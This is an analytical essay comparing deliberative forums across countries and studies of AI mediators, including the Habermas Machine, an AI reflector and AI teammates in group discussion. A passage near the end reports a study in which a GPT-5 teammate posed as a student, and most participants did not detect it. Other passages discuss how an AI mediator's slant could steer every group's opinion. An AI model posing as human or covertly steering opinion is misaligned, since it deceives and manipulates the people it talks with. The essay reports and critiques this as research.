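### More favourable, but no closer

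At the 2023 forum, favourable views of AI rose across countries, but the countries' views did not converge. Later forums used the same measure, which combines three questions about everyday life, work and personal life. The table shows the countries with the lowest and highest figures at each forum, in per cent, and the range between them in percentage points.

| Forum | Lowest country | Highest country | Range |
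|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States, 49.8 → 54.4 | Brazil, 77.6 → 81.7 | 27.8 → 27.3 |
| 2024 | South Africa, 62.7 → 63.8 | Nigeria, 77.2 → 88.7 | 14.5 → 24.9 |
| 2025 | United States, 38.2 → 47.2 | India, 77.7 → 82.3 | 39.5 → 35.1 |

In 2023 the range shrank by half a point, which is too small a change to mean much with about 400 participants per country. The published comparison with the controls covers the policy proposals but not this question, so it is unclear how much of the rise the forum caused.

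In 2024 the countries again moved in the same direction, but their range grew by ten points. South Africa accounts for all of the growth. Its figure rose by 1.1 points, while the other four countries rose by 8.4 to 11.8 points and stayed within six points of one another.

The American figures also show how much a forum's result can depend on its date. Americans who deliberated in 2025 ended at 47.2 per cent, below where the 2023 sample had started. The starting figure fell by 11.6 points in those two years, more than twice the 4.6 points gained during the 2023 forum. The two samples were different people discussing different technologies, so a change in public opinion may not explain the whole drop.

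### What chatbots should be allowed to do

Whether AI has been good for someone is partly a question of fact, but most of the forum's proposals were about what companies and users should be allowed to do. The table shows the percentage of participants who favoured each of six 2023 proposals before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
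| Draw perspectives from international organizations, even against local views | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 | 22.9 → 7.9 |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 | 11.2 → 13.2 |
| Be humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 | 9.8 → 14.1 |
| Give replies some find offensive, if users are informed | 56.0 → 49.7 | 41.1 → 41.9 | 47.9 → 50.8 | 44.5 → 50.7 | 14.9 → 8.9 |
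| Be open to any use, including romance, if users are informed | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 | 11.9 → 1.1 |
| Use online activity to personalize replies | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 | 37.0 → 32.9 |

The proposal on international organizations is the clearest case of convergence. Brazil started highest and came down, Spain started lowest and went up, and both changes were larger than chance would explain compared with the controls. The four control groups stayed as far apart as before. A briefing that favoured one side would have tended to push both countries in the same direction.

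Participants in all four countries became more opposed to the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge, and the range of ratings across countries grew slightly. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the fall in ratings clearly exceeded any change among the controls. Ratings also fell in Germany, but the difference from the controls there could be due to chance. This common shift is better documented than the one on AI's impact, and it concerns a moral question.

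Spain went from the country least in favour of humanlike chatbots to the one most in favour. Its average on the 0-to-10 scale rose from 4.80 to 5.57, crossing the midpoint, while the averages for Germany and the United States fell below it. A country's starting position therefore did not predict which side of the midpoint it ended on, so this is a mild case of fragmentation. Whether the countries moved further apart depends on the measure, because the range of the percentages grew by almost half while the gap between the highest and lowest average ratings stayed at about 0.8.

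Offensive replies are a more ordinary case of partial convergence. Brazil, initially the most permissive country, became less so, and its change differed clearly from that of its controls. Germany hardly moved. By the end, support was close to 50 per cent in Brazil, Spain and the United States. Reporting only whether a majority was in favour would have separated Brazil from the other two over a difference of about one point.

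After deliberation, support for the proposal on romantic relationships converged at about 37 per cent in all four countries, but opposition did not converge. It ranged from 43.8 to 50.2 per cent before deliberation and from 42.6 to 50.5 per cent after it. Nearly all the narrowing in support came from increases in Spain and Germany. German support rose by 11.5 points while opposition there stayed at about 50 per cent. The rise in support matched a fall in the number of people who had answered "do not know" or placed themselves in the middle.

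German participants had also started 1.1 points below German controls on this proposal, the largest such difference in any country. At the start, the average ratings of the four control groups were closer together than those of the participants. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect who happened to take part in Germany. Opponents of the proposal outnumbered supporters in every country throughout.

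Personalization based on a user's online activity divided the countries most, and discussion barely changed that. About two-thirds of Brazilians were still in favour afterwards, compared with a third of Germans. Asking for the user's permission raised support in all four countries and produced a majority in each, but Brazil and Germany were still 25 points apart.

Six proposals can't show which outcome is typical, since others could give a different impression. The published averages for the 35 proposals that people rated from 0 to 10 give a broader picture. Among participants, the average gap between the highest and lowest country fell from 1.15 points before the forum to 0.99 after it, and the gap narrowed on 23 of the 35 proposals. Among controls, the average gap rose from 0.89 to 0.94. This suggests a modest convergence that did not happen without the forum. But the participants started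 further apart than the controls and ended about the same distance apart, so part of the narrowing may have been unusual samples drifting back towards the ordinary differences between the countries.

### India and the United States on AI glasses

In the November 2025 forum on wearable devices, 319 Americans and 261 Indians considered the same proposals in separate discussions. The figures below show the percentage in favour and come from the American report and its Indian counterpart, also by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

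| Proposal | India | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 75.0 → 79.6 | 62.7 → 80.4 | 12.3 → 0.8 |
| The glasses should record only when the user tells them to | 81.0 → 81.2 | 72.5 → 85.5 | 8.5 → 4.3 |
| The glasses should always watch and decide for themselves when to record | 52.5 → 39.4 | 18.2 → 16.0 | 34.3 → 23.4 |
| Governments should decide how people use the glasses in public | 64.9 → 74.1 | 31.6 → 38.9 | 33.3 → 35.2 |

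The two countries came to agree that workplaces and schools should set their own rules, mostly because Americans changed their views. Average ratings of glasses that record without being prompted fell in both countries, and support fell much further in India, which narrowed the gap. The countries remained far apart on the role of government, probably because public trust in government takes more than a weekend to change. One Indian participant said that government has the "strongest authority" in public affairs, while many Americans distrusted its motives and competence.

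American support for government rules rose by 7.3 points, but the share who didn't know fell by 7.4, and the average rating hardly changed. As with romantic chatbots in Germany, the percentage in favour can rise because people form an opinion for the first time. This can make two countries appear to move together even if few people in one of them have changed their minds.

Comparing levels of support between countries is also risky because participants in one country may be more willing to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Before deliberation, most Indian participants agreed with each of four statements about who should decide how the glasses are used in public: the people using them, companies, governments, and the AI assistant. They may have wanted all four to have a say, or they may have been readier than Americans to agree. The order of preferences within each country is less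 affected by this tendency. After deliberation, Indians put governments slightly ahead of individuals, whereas Americans put individuals far ahead of governments, so the disagreement on this point is probably real.

The samples also represent different parts of their countries' populations. In the Indian sample, 63 per cent of participants lived in urban areas and 45 per cent had a degree, although most Indians live in the countryside and only a small minority are graduates. An online forum in Hindi most easily reaches people with internet access. Rural Indians might have agreed with the Americans more or less than this sample did.

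### When the briefing and the sponsor are the same

Germans and Brazilians read the same arguments about personalization, so the briefing is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 points that remained between them. Translation or the discussions themselves could account for some of it, but the most plausible explanation is that the two publics want different things.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because people in each country may have responded to the same well-written argument or the same omission in the briefing. An organizer could test this by writing two briefings and giving each to half the groups in every country. If Spaniards and Americans agreed only when they had read the same version, the text would be the likely cause. No forum in the series reports doing this.

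The four countries in the 2023 forum also shared a sponsor, Meta, which selected them and helps decide which topics are suitable. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 2025 forum on AI agents also involved Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Outside organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked its briefing for balance and accuracy. Such a check can catch a slanted argument but is less likely to change the choice of questions.

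Participants in the five countries that took part in 2024 preferred AI agents tailored to a culture or region over standardized ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the same preference in India and the United States, where people wanted the agent to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language. The preference therefore appeared in six countries, with India taking part twice. The finding also suits companies that sell personalized products, and participants were choosing among forms of AI agent that the organizers had described to them. If a forum had asked whether companies should build such agents at all, participants might have agreed less, or agreed on something else.

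Some results, however, went against the sponsor's interests. Meta sells AI glasses, yet American opposition to glasses that are always watching rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the laboratory, reports in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* that participants in 2024 were uncomfortable with agents that complete tasks without making clear what they are doing. Sponsorship seems a bigger problem for the choice of questions than for the answers.

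World Wide Views has fewer commercial interests behind it, but its panels share even more. They all watch the same videos and answer the same multiple-choice questions, which makes it possible to compare dozens of countries at once. In 2009 about 4,000 people in 38 countries took part, and around nine in ten of them wanted governments to reach a deal at that year's climate summit in Copenhagen. The agreement spanned rich and poor countries, but everyone had just watched the same introduction to the dangers of climate change, and the event was held to send a message to the summit.

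Its design also rules out a test of convergence, because participants vote only after their discussion. The results show how far apart the panels ended, but the panels may have agreed just as much before the discussion. A local partner recruits each panel, aiming for a varied mix of residents, and the quality of recruitment varies by country. Differences between national panels may therefore reflect the partners' methods as well as national opinion.

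### Assisted dying in three places

Forums that different bodies organize independently do not share a briefing, a moderator or a sponsor. Agreement between them is therefore harder to dismiss as a product of the method, but disagreement is harder to interpret, because any of these differences could be the cause. Three recent forums on assisted dying, all led by human facilitators, are an example. Jersey's government commissioned a citizens' jury in 2021, the French prime minister asked for a national citizens' convention that met from December 2022 to April 2023, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body in London, ran a jury for England in 2024.

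| | Jersey | France | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Letters to random addresses | Calls to random telephone numbers | Letters to random addresses |
| Question | Should assisted dying be permitted, and if so, under what circumstances? | Does the framework for end-of-life care suit the situations people face, or should it change? | Should the law be changed to permit assisted dying? |
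| In favour of assisted dying | 18 of 23 (78%) | 76% of votes, in a convention of 184 members | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| Who should qualify | Adults with a terminal illness or unbearable suffering | No single answer; members disagreed about minors, for example | Mainly people with a terminal illness who can decide for themselves |

The three majorities are very similar, even though the organizers worked separately and the French members met for 27 days over nine weekends, far longer than either jury. The small differences between the results mean little, since two changed votes would have moved the result by almost nine points in Jersey and seven in England.

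The groups ended in similar places, but showing that they converged also requires a measure of where they began. Opinion polls in Britain and France had shown majorities in favour of assisted dying for years. The organizers in England selected jurors so that their initial views roughly reflected those of the public. Random samples from three publics that already leaned the same way would probably produce three majorities without any discussion. The forums do show that majority support lasted through long exposure to evidence and to people who disagreed.

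The questions differed in ways that could have affected the results. The English question asked whether to make one change to the law. The French question did not mention assisted dying, so members were free to conclude that the country mainly needed better palliative care (care that relieves the symptoms of serious illness). They did call for much better access to palliative care, and nearly all of them wanted some change to the existing framework. A majority still supported assisted dying, which suggests that the result did not depend on asking about it directly. The wording in Jersey invited jurors to attach conditions, which may have made it easier for hesitant people to vote yes.

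Agreement is weaker on what the law should say. Someone with a painful condition that is not fatal could qualify under the Jersey jury's recommendation but not under a law limited to terminal illness. In 2024 Jersey's parliament backed assisted dying for terminally ill people and rejected it for others with unbearable suffering. In France, supporters also disagreed about whether patients should take the lethal substance themselves or a doctor could administer it. Counting each forum as a vote for assisted dying hides these disagreements, just as counting votes for the Bloomfield Track hid whether supporters wanted it for the village or for the forest.

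The forums differed less in their reasons than in their conditions for eligibility. In France and England, supporters spoke of relieving suffering and letting people choose how they die, while opponents worried that vulnerable people would come under pressure. People on both sides recognized these as the main considerations, so the forums seem to have understood the question in a similar way. They may have disagreed about who should qualify because people weighed the considerations differently. Someone who fears pressure on disabled people has a strong reason to require a terminal illness, while someone who cares most about choice has little reason to. None of the forums measured these weights in a way that allows comparison with the others.

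## AI that writes a group's common statement

An AI mediator writes the text that group members accept or reject, whereas the platform in the Stanford and Meta forums only ran the meetings. If the same mediator writes for many separate groups, their statements may be similar because the members think alike, or only because the same AI wrote them.

The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 UK residents. The team collected the data in 2023 with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that is far behind the models of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model would write such statements. They are more useful for understanding the procedure, which developers of later systems have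 borrowed or modified.

### From private opinions to a final vote

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion. Opinions averaged 65 words and usually gave both a position and a reason for it.
2. A version of Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters takes all the opinions as input and generates 16 candidate statements for the group.
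3. A smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and selects a winner. It repeats this simulated election with new candidates, so that members have several statements to compare.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
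6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The system generates revised candidates from the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques, runs the simulated election again and gives members several revised statements to rank.
7. The members choose between the winning revised statement and the initial one.

Members also rate their own position on each question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", before and after the whole session. These ratings, unlike the group statement, can show whether anyone's view changed.

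The predictions in step 3 come from a model that the researchers trained on rankings by earlier participants. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the scores translate into probabilities:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance that the person prefers A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73 per cent chance. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that this part of the system, the simulated election, did more than any other component to produce statements that members endorsed. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, says that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024, predicted people's rankings less accurately than the specially trained model when the researchers only prompted it. A mediator built by prompting a chatbot may therefore behave quite differently,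 though a 2024 comparison doesn't show whether today's models still need the special training.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose three members of a group favour a policy and two oppose it, and the model has written three nearly identical statements in favour and one against. If members voted only for their first choice, the three supporters might each pick a different statement, and the statement against would win with two votes. In pairwise comparisons, each statement in favour beats the one against three to two, so one of them wins.

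Two groups with identical opinions could end with different statements if their organizers chose different rules for selecting one. Suppose five members would rate statement X at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and would all rate statement Y at 6. X wins a pairwise vote by four to one and has the higher average, but Y is better for the least satisfied member. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes a successor that is meant to produce statements like Y. It builds a statement piece by piece and scores it by how well it fits the member it fits worst. It measures fit by the probability a language model assigns to the text given that member's opinion. *Habermolt* (2026) changes who takes part, by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

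The explainer on LessWrong also describes one group's discussion of compulsory voting. The winning initial statement leaned against it and proposed that the government find non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which no member had suggested. Four of the five members ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote. A mediator can evidently add ideas as well as combine members' ideas. If it offered the same idea to every group discussing compulsory voting, the groups could agree on something that none of them had thought of.

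### What changed inside the groups

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received instructions and could earn a generous bonus for statements that the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

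Preferring a statement is different from changing one's mind. For that, Tessler and colleagues used the position ratings to calculate an index:

group agreement = difference between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree

On the agreement index, a group split three to two scores 20, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about eight on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

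A single switch from three–two to four–one adds 40 points, so an average rise of eight would result if one group in five made that switch and nothing else changed. Members' own reports are consistent with a fairly modest shift. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent.

Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect in a separate experiment, where 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements and group agreement stayed about the same (an estimated change of −0.5 points). These participants also skipped the critique, so the difference can't be attributed to the AI alone. Live discussion can narrow differences without a mediator's draft, as it did in every condition of *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, including the one without guided reflection.

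Groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The researchers suggest that convergence may come from having a mediator draft a common text, whether the mediator is a person or an AI system. The evidence for this is imperfect, because members in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, but it gives little reason to think that a group needs an AI mediator to converge. The machine's practical advantage was that it produced a statement in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

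To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then drew a line from a sentence rejecting the proposal to one supporting it and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. In groups that started out divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in those revised after critiques, so the critiques gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

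Newer models don't necessarily protect minority opinions at a larger scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Summarizing for 1,000 people is harder than mediating for five, and people whose views are missing from a summary can't object before it is final. The critique round may be what protected minorities in the small groups.

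Despite this extra weight, the majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for the minority side. Parallel groups with opposite majorities would therefore tend to move further apart. The agreement index wouldn't show this split, because a group that unanimously supports a policy and one that unanimously opposes it both score 100.

### The same nine questions in separate groups

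The experiment closest to a test of parallel deliberation is a virtual citizens' assembly the team held in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for such assemblies, selected 200 people who reflected the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions and used the Habermas Machine in small groups. Unlike a full assembly, this one had no expert witnesses or time for fact-finding. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could look for shifts in opinion across groups.

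Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of the nine. The table gives the percentage on the "agree" side of the scale.

| Position | Before | After | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK should try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| The UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39 | 51 | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| The UK should encourage national pride | 42 | 57 | Weaker (P < 0.05) |
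| The UK should raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 | Weaker (P < 0.05) |
| The UK should reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 | Weaker (P < 0.05) |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings could easily be due to chance. Views on the remaining questions, about the retirement age and the value of the internet, showed no clear common shift.

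Tessler and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, meaning that they did not commit to it as a test before seeing the data. If the nine questions are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold of P < 0.05 even if there are no real shifts. The shifts on prisons and asylum remain significant after correcting for this, but the other three are less certain.

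The researchers call these "convergent shifts", but the percentages pool everyone in the assembly, so they do not show whether the groups came closer together. Suppose two of the five members in every group favour a policy at first. Half the groups then become unanimously in favour and the other half unanimously opposed. Overall support rises from 40 to 50 per cent, but the groups end up as far apart as possible.

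The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the spread of opinion changed. If each person counts as 1 (in favour) or 0 (not in favour), the total variance is the share in favour multiplied by the share not in favour. On asylum it rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.250, because opinion moved closer to an even split. On national pride it hardly changed. Group agreement rose across the nine questions taken together, so variance within groups probably fell. If it also fell on these two questions, variance between groups must have grown, and the groups moved apart even as average support rose. On prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, total variance fell, which is compatible with convergence. A direct calculation from the team's published data would be better than this inference.

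Support on asylum would not have risen from 39 to 51 per cent if groups had just followed their own majorities. With 39 per cent of the public in favour, about 30 per cent of random groups of five start with a majority in favour. If every group had moved entirely to its majority's side, support would have fallen to around 30 per cent, though the exact figure is uncertain because this calculation ignores people who were neutral. Something therefore pushed many groups towards support, even though most groups started on the other side.

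Participants may have shifted because the arguments for admitting asylum seekers are more persuasive than those against, or were less familiar to them. The mock juries on punitive damages, which had no AI, also shifted in a common direction, which the researchers attributed to stronger arguments on one side. Participants' views could also have changed because they wrote down a reason for them or answered the same question twice. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the stated position, so a growing readiness to agree might have contributed too. The mediator may also have favoured one side.

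### A slant that every group shares

Four of the five shifts were towards positions more common on the British left, and the shift on national pride was towards one more common on the right. A simple left-wing slant in the model would therefore not explain all of them, but it could explain some. Tessler and colleagues tested for such an effect by giving each group a bias score for each question. The score is the proportion of the group's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, measured along the line from rejection to support. They then asked whether groups with higher scores moved more:

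share of members who moved towards agreeing = a + b × bias score

Here a is the movement expected in a group whose statements all fell on the "disagree" side, and b is the extra movement in a group whose statements all fell on the "agree" side. The estimate for b was 0.11, with P = 0.152, and the researchers concluded that the evidence "argues against the claim that LLM bias drives the consistent change". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that Chinchilla is.)

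That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. The estimate of 0.11 means that the share of members who moved was 11 percentage points higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 26 points, which is compatible with no effect or a considerable one. Slant was also measured imprecisely, since the position of members' written opinions along the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in their own ratings. Errors of this kind usually pull an estimate towards zero.

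Even a precise estimate would have left the main question open, because the test can only detect a slant that is stronger in some groups than in others. If the model slanted its statements equally for every group, the bias scores would barely differ, and the regression would have almost no variation to use. The intercept, a, would include the resulting movement along with the effects of every other cause of a common shift.

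The score can also miss a slant entirely. A statement on asylum could match the group's median position exactly but give a vivid reason for letting people in and a vague one for keeping them out. It would still score as neutral. If the model wrote this way for every group, opinion could shift in every group while b stayed at zero.

Detecting a shared slant requires comparing groups that consider the same questions with different mediators or none. An organizer could randomly assign groups to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built on a different model, a human mediator, or a control condition in which people write down their opinion and answer the questionnaire again. A shift that also appeared in the control groups would not be due to mediation. If it appeared with all three mediators but not in the control groups, the exchange of arguments would be the likely cause. If it appeared only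 with the Habermas Machine, that system would be the likely cause. A shift with both AI mediators but not the human one would suggest a slant that the two models share. The virtual assembly had no comparison group.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities, some with an AI facilitator and some without. Participants strongly preferred having a facilitator, but it did not increase consensus overall, perhaps because groups without one already agreed so well that there was little room for improvement. However, it could raise the amount some charities received and lower it for others, even when it did little more than summarize the discussion. The researchers could detect this influence because they could compare the results with the decisions of unassisted groups.

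Small slants can also build up when people respond to text that an AI system has altered. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system with a fixed bias rewrites what people tell one another. The effect of that bias grows as people form new opinions from the rewritten messages and pass them on. A group using the Habermas Machine goes through only one round of revision, which limits this effect. The risk would be greater in the scheme for 1,000 residents that Tessler and colleagues sketched, because the same mediator would write the statements at all three stages.

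People's trust in the system may be another influence that all groups share. The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a reply by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that participants may see the system as objective because they misunderstand the choices behind its design, such as how it ranks statements. If people accept a statement more readily because they think a machine has no opinions, they will do so in every group. Researchers could measure this effect by telling half the groups that a person wrote the statements.

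### Agreement on wording and agreement on reasons

A more basic criticism is that the procedure has the wrong goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to bring people to agreement and then took agreement as evidence that it had worked. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks whether members resolve anything or just accept a "linguistic compromise". The experiments did not measure whether members came to respect or trust people on the other side, which Sætra considers essential to deliberation.

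Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), develops the argument in most detail. Members never defend their positions to one another or reply directly to anyone who objects. The machine takes their opinions as given and calculates which text will satisfy them best, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their opinions should be. A session also cannot end by finding that two positions are irreconcilable, because failing to produce an agreed statement counts as a failure. Palomo Hernández reads Habermas as saying that people must be open to agreement for discussion to be worthwhile, but not that they must reach it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what sort of agreement a machine can generate.

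In the dispute over the Bloomfield Track, an AI mediator could have written a statement in favour of keeping the road that both the Pragmatists and the Optimists endorsed. It would have had no incentive to mention their different reasons if doing so reduced the number of endorsements.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could include both a point of agreement and a point of disagreement, and so set the agenda for the next discussion. Tessler and colleagues also say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to amend or reject, and that the machine should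 not make binding policy.

They also have some evidence that members changed their opinions rather than just agreeing on wording. The more strongly members endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected the initial ratings of the rest of the group. In surveys, members also reported little unwanted pressure. These results make it unlikely that the statements merely hid fixed opinions, but they don't show that members changed their minds for the same reasons, or for good ones.

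The reply also makes agreement between groups harder to interpret. If endorsing a statement can mean either "I believe this" or "this is a fair account of our disagreement", two groups that endorse similar texts may have different opinions. Comparing their statements would then be a poor test of convergence, so researchers would also need the members' individual ratings. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that organizers could prompt the Habermas Machine to highlight areas of disagreement instead of writing a consensus statement. That might be more informative for groups that remain divided.

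Vagueness is a related problem, since almost anyone could endorse a statement that asylum policy should be "fair but firm", including people who want opposite policies. In the small groups, outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those by human mediators, so they did not win endorsement just by being vaguer. But according to the follow-up, aiming for endorsement in much larger groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". If many groups each received such a statement, the groups would appear to agree because the statements left out whatever divided them.

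*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores the ambiguity of statements from the Habermas Machine, using about 70 statements from different groups on each of eight topics. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) score statements higher for being specific, giving reasons and acknowledging other perspectives. They gave 44 students a tool that predicts how much support a draft policy would have. Students who could also listen to the reasons behind the predictions wrote statements that acknowledged more viewpoints than students who saw only the level of support.

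Parallel groups could be compared more directly by having each group apply its statement to specific cases. On asylum, for instance, the members might decide whether to admit a person fleeing a war who has already passed through a safe country. If groups with nearly identical statements decided the case differently, they would have agreed mostly on wording.

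## AI that questions, advises or argues with participants

An AI mediator changes the text that a group votes on. An AI system can also change participants' opinions and arguments, either by talking to them one at a time before the discussion or by joining it. A neutral questioner asks people what they think and why without recommending an answer, while an adviser argues for one. A teammate takes part as if it were another member, supporting or opposing what the others propose.

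### Seven minutes of questions before a discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 Americans formed 391 groups of three. Each group was given one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. Participants read a short factual briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes either talking to the AI Reflector, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Afterward, each group discussed its policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

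The Reflector was instructed to help people state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It was also told not to praise or criticize anyone's view, or try to make it less extreme. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a web search instead of answering.

During the discussion, the distance between a group's two most extreme members fell by 0.56 points after AI reflection, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. This ranking is weak evidence that AI reflection helps a group to agree, because the researchers report no test of whether the three falls differ. The figures also leave out any change during the seven minutes before the discussion. After those seven minutes, people who had reflected in writing held more extreme opinions than people who had watched the video, so part of the larger fall in their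 groups may only have reversed that difference.

Average opinion moved in the same direction in all three conditions. Across the whole experiment, support fell by 0.34 points on facial recognition and 0.33 on Medicaid, and hardly changed on broadcasting. The total change per person was also similar, at 0.73 points with the Reflector, 0.76 with written reflection and 0.79 with the video. The Reflector is therefore unlikely to have caused the shift, which probably came from the briefing, the discussion or the repeated questionnaire.

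The Reflector did affect when people changed their minds. About 30 per cent of those who talked to it changed their rating while doing so, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. Reflector users then changed their ratings less than the video watchers did during the discussion. If people do more of their rethinking before they meet, less of it depends on who else is in their group, which might bring parallel groups closer together. The paper does not report how much the groups' averages differed, so whether this happened is unknown.

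Its results are more informative for the 88 like-minded groups, in which no two members started on opposite sides. Members of these groups moved an average of 0.32 points away from the midpoint during the discussion, while members of the 303 mixed groups hardly moved away from it. The like-minded groups' average shift was 0.24 points after AI reflection and 0.35 or 0.36 in the other two conditions, a difference that could easily be chance. Seven minutes of neutral questions evidently did not prevent group polarization. At the overall average shift, two like-minded groups on opposite sides would end up about 0.6 points further apart.

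The clearest benefit of the Reflector was better discussion. A language model scored each message on points such as whether it gave reasons and addressed counterarguments seriously. Groups that had used the Reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected in writing. The same model was both Reflector and judge, so its scores might favour a style that the Reflector's questions had encouraged. Human scores for a sample of 108 messages mostly matched the model's, which makes this less of a concern.

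### Teammates that agree or object

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) asked 217 university students to discuss in groups how to program a self-driving car that can save ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The car could swerve, stay on course or choose at random. Some groups had three students, while others had two students and a GPT-5 teammate that posed as a student. The researchers instructed the teammate either to be warm and build consensus or to question ideas and raise alternatives. Only about a quarter of the students with an AI teammate detected it.

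Students with a supportive AI teammate backed up or qualified 86 per cent of their claims, compared with 76 per cent in all-human groups. Groups with either kind of AI teammate also moved between moral themes less, though this may be partly because they had one fewer student.

Students' final choices did not differ reliably by type of teammate. About a fifth of students changed their answer after ten minutes of discussion. The estimated chance of changing was 30 per cent with a contrarian teammate, 21 per cent with a supportive one and 17 per cent with neither. These estimates are very imprecise. The chance with a contrarian teammate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 51 per cent, so a considerable effect remains possible.

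Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the groups ended closer together, because the analysis covered whether students changed their answer, not how much final answers varied between groups. The effect should depend on where each group starts. A teammate that supports whatever its group favours would push groups with opposite leanings apart, while one that objects would push them towards each other.

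In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues studied which way participants' views moved. Sixteen students at Delft University of Technology, in four groups, discussed two Dutch climate policies, using a different AI system for each. One system compared the conversation with profiles drawn from a national survey of more than 12,000 people. It then chose a profile whose views were missing and posted objections from that perspective, with evidence. The other summarized common ground and suggested compromises.

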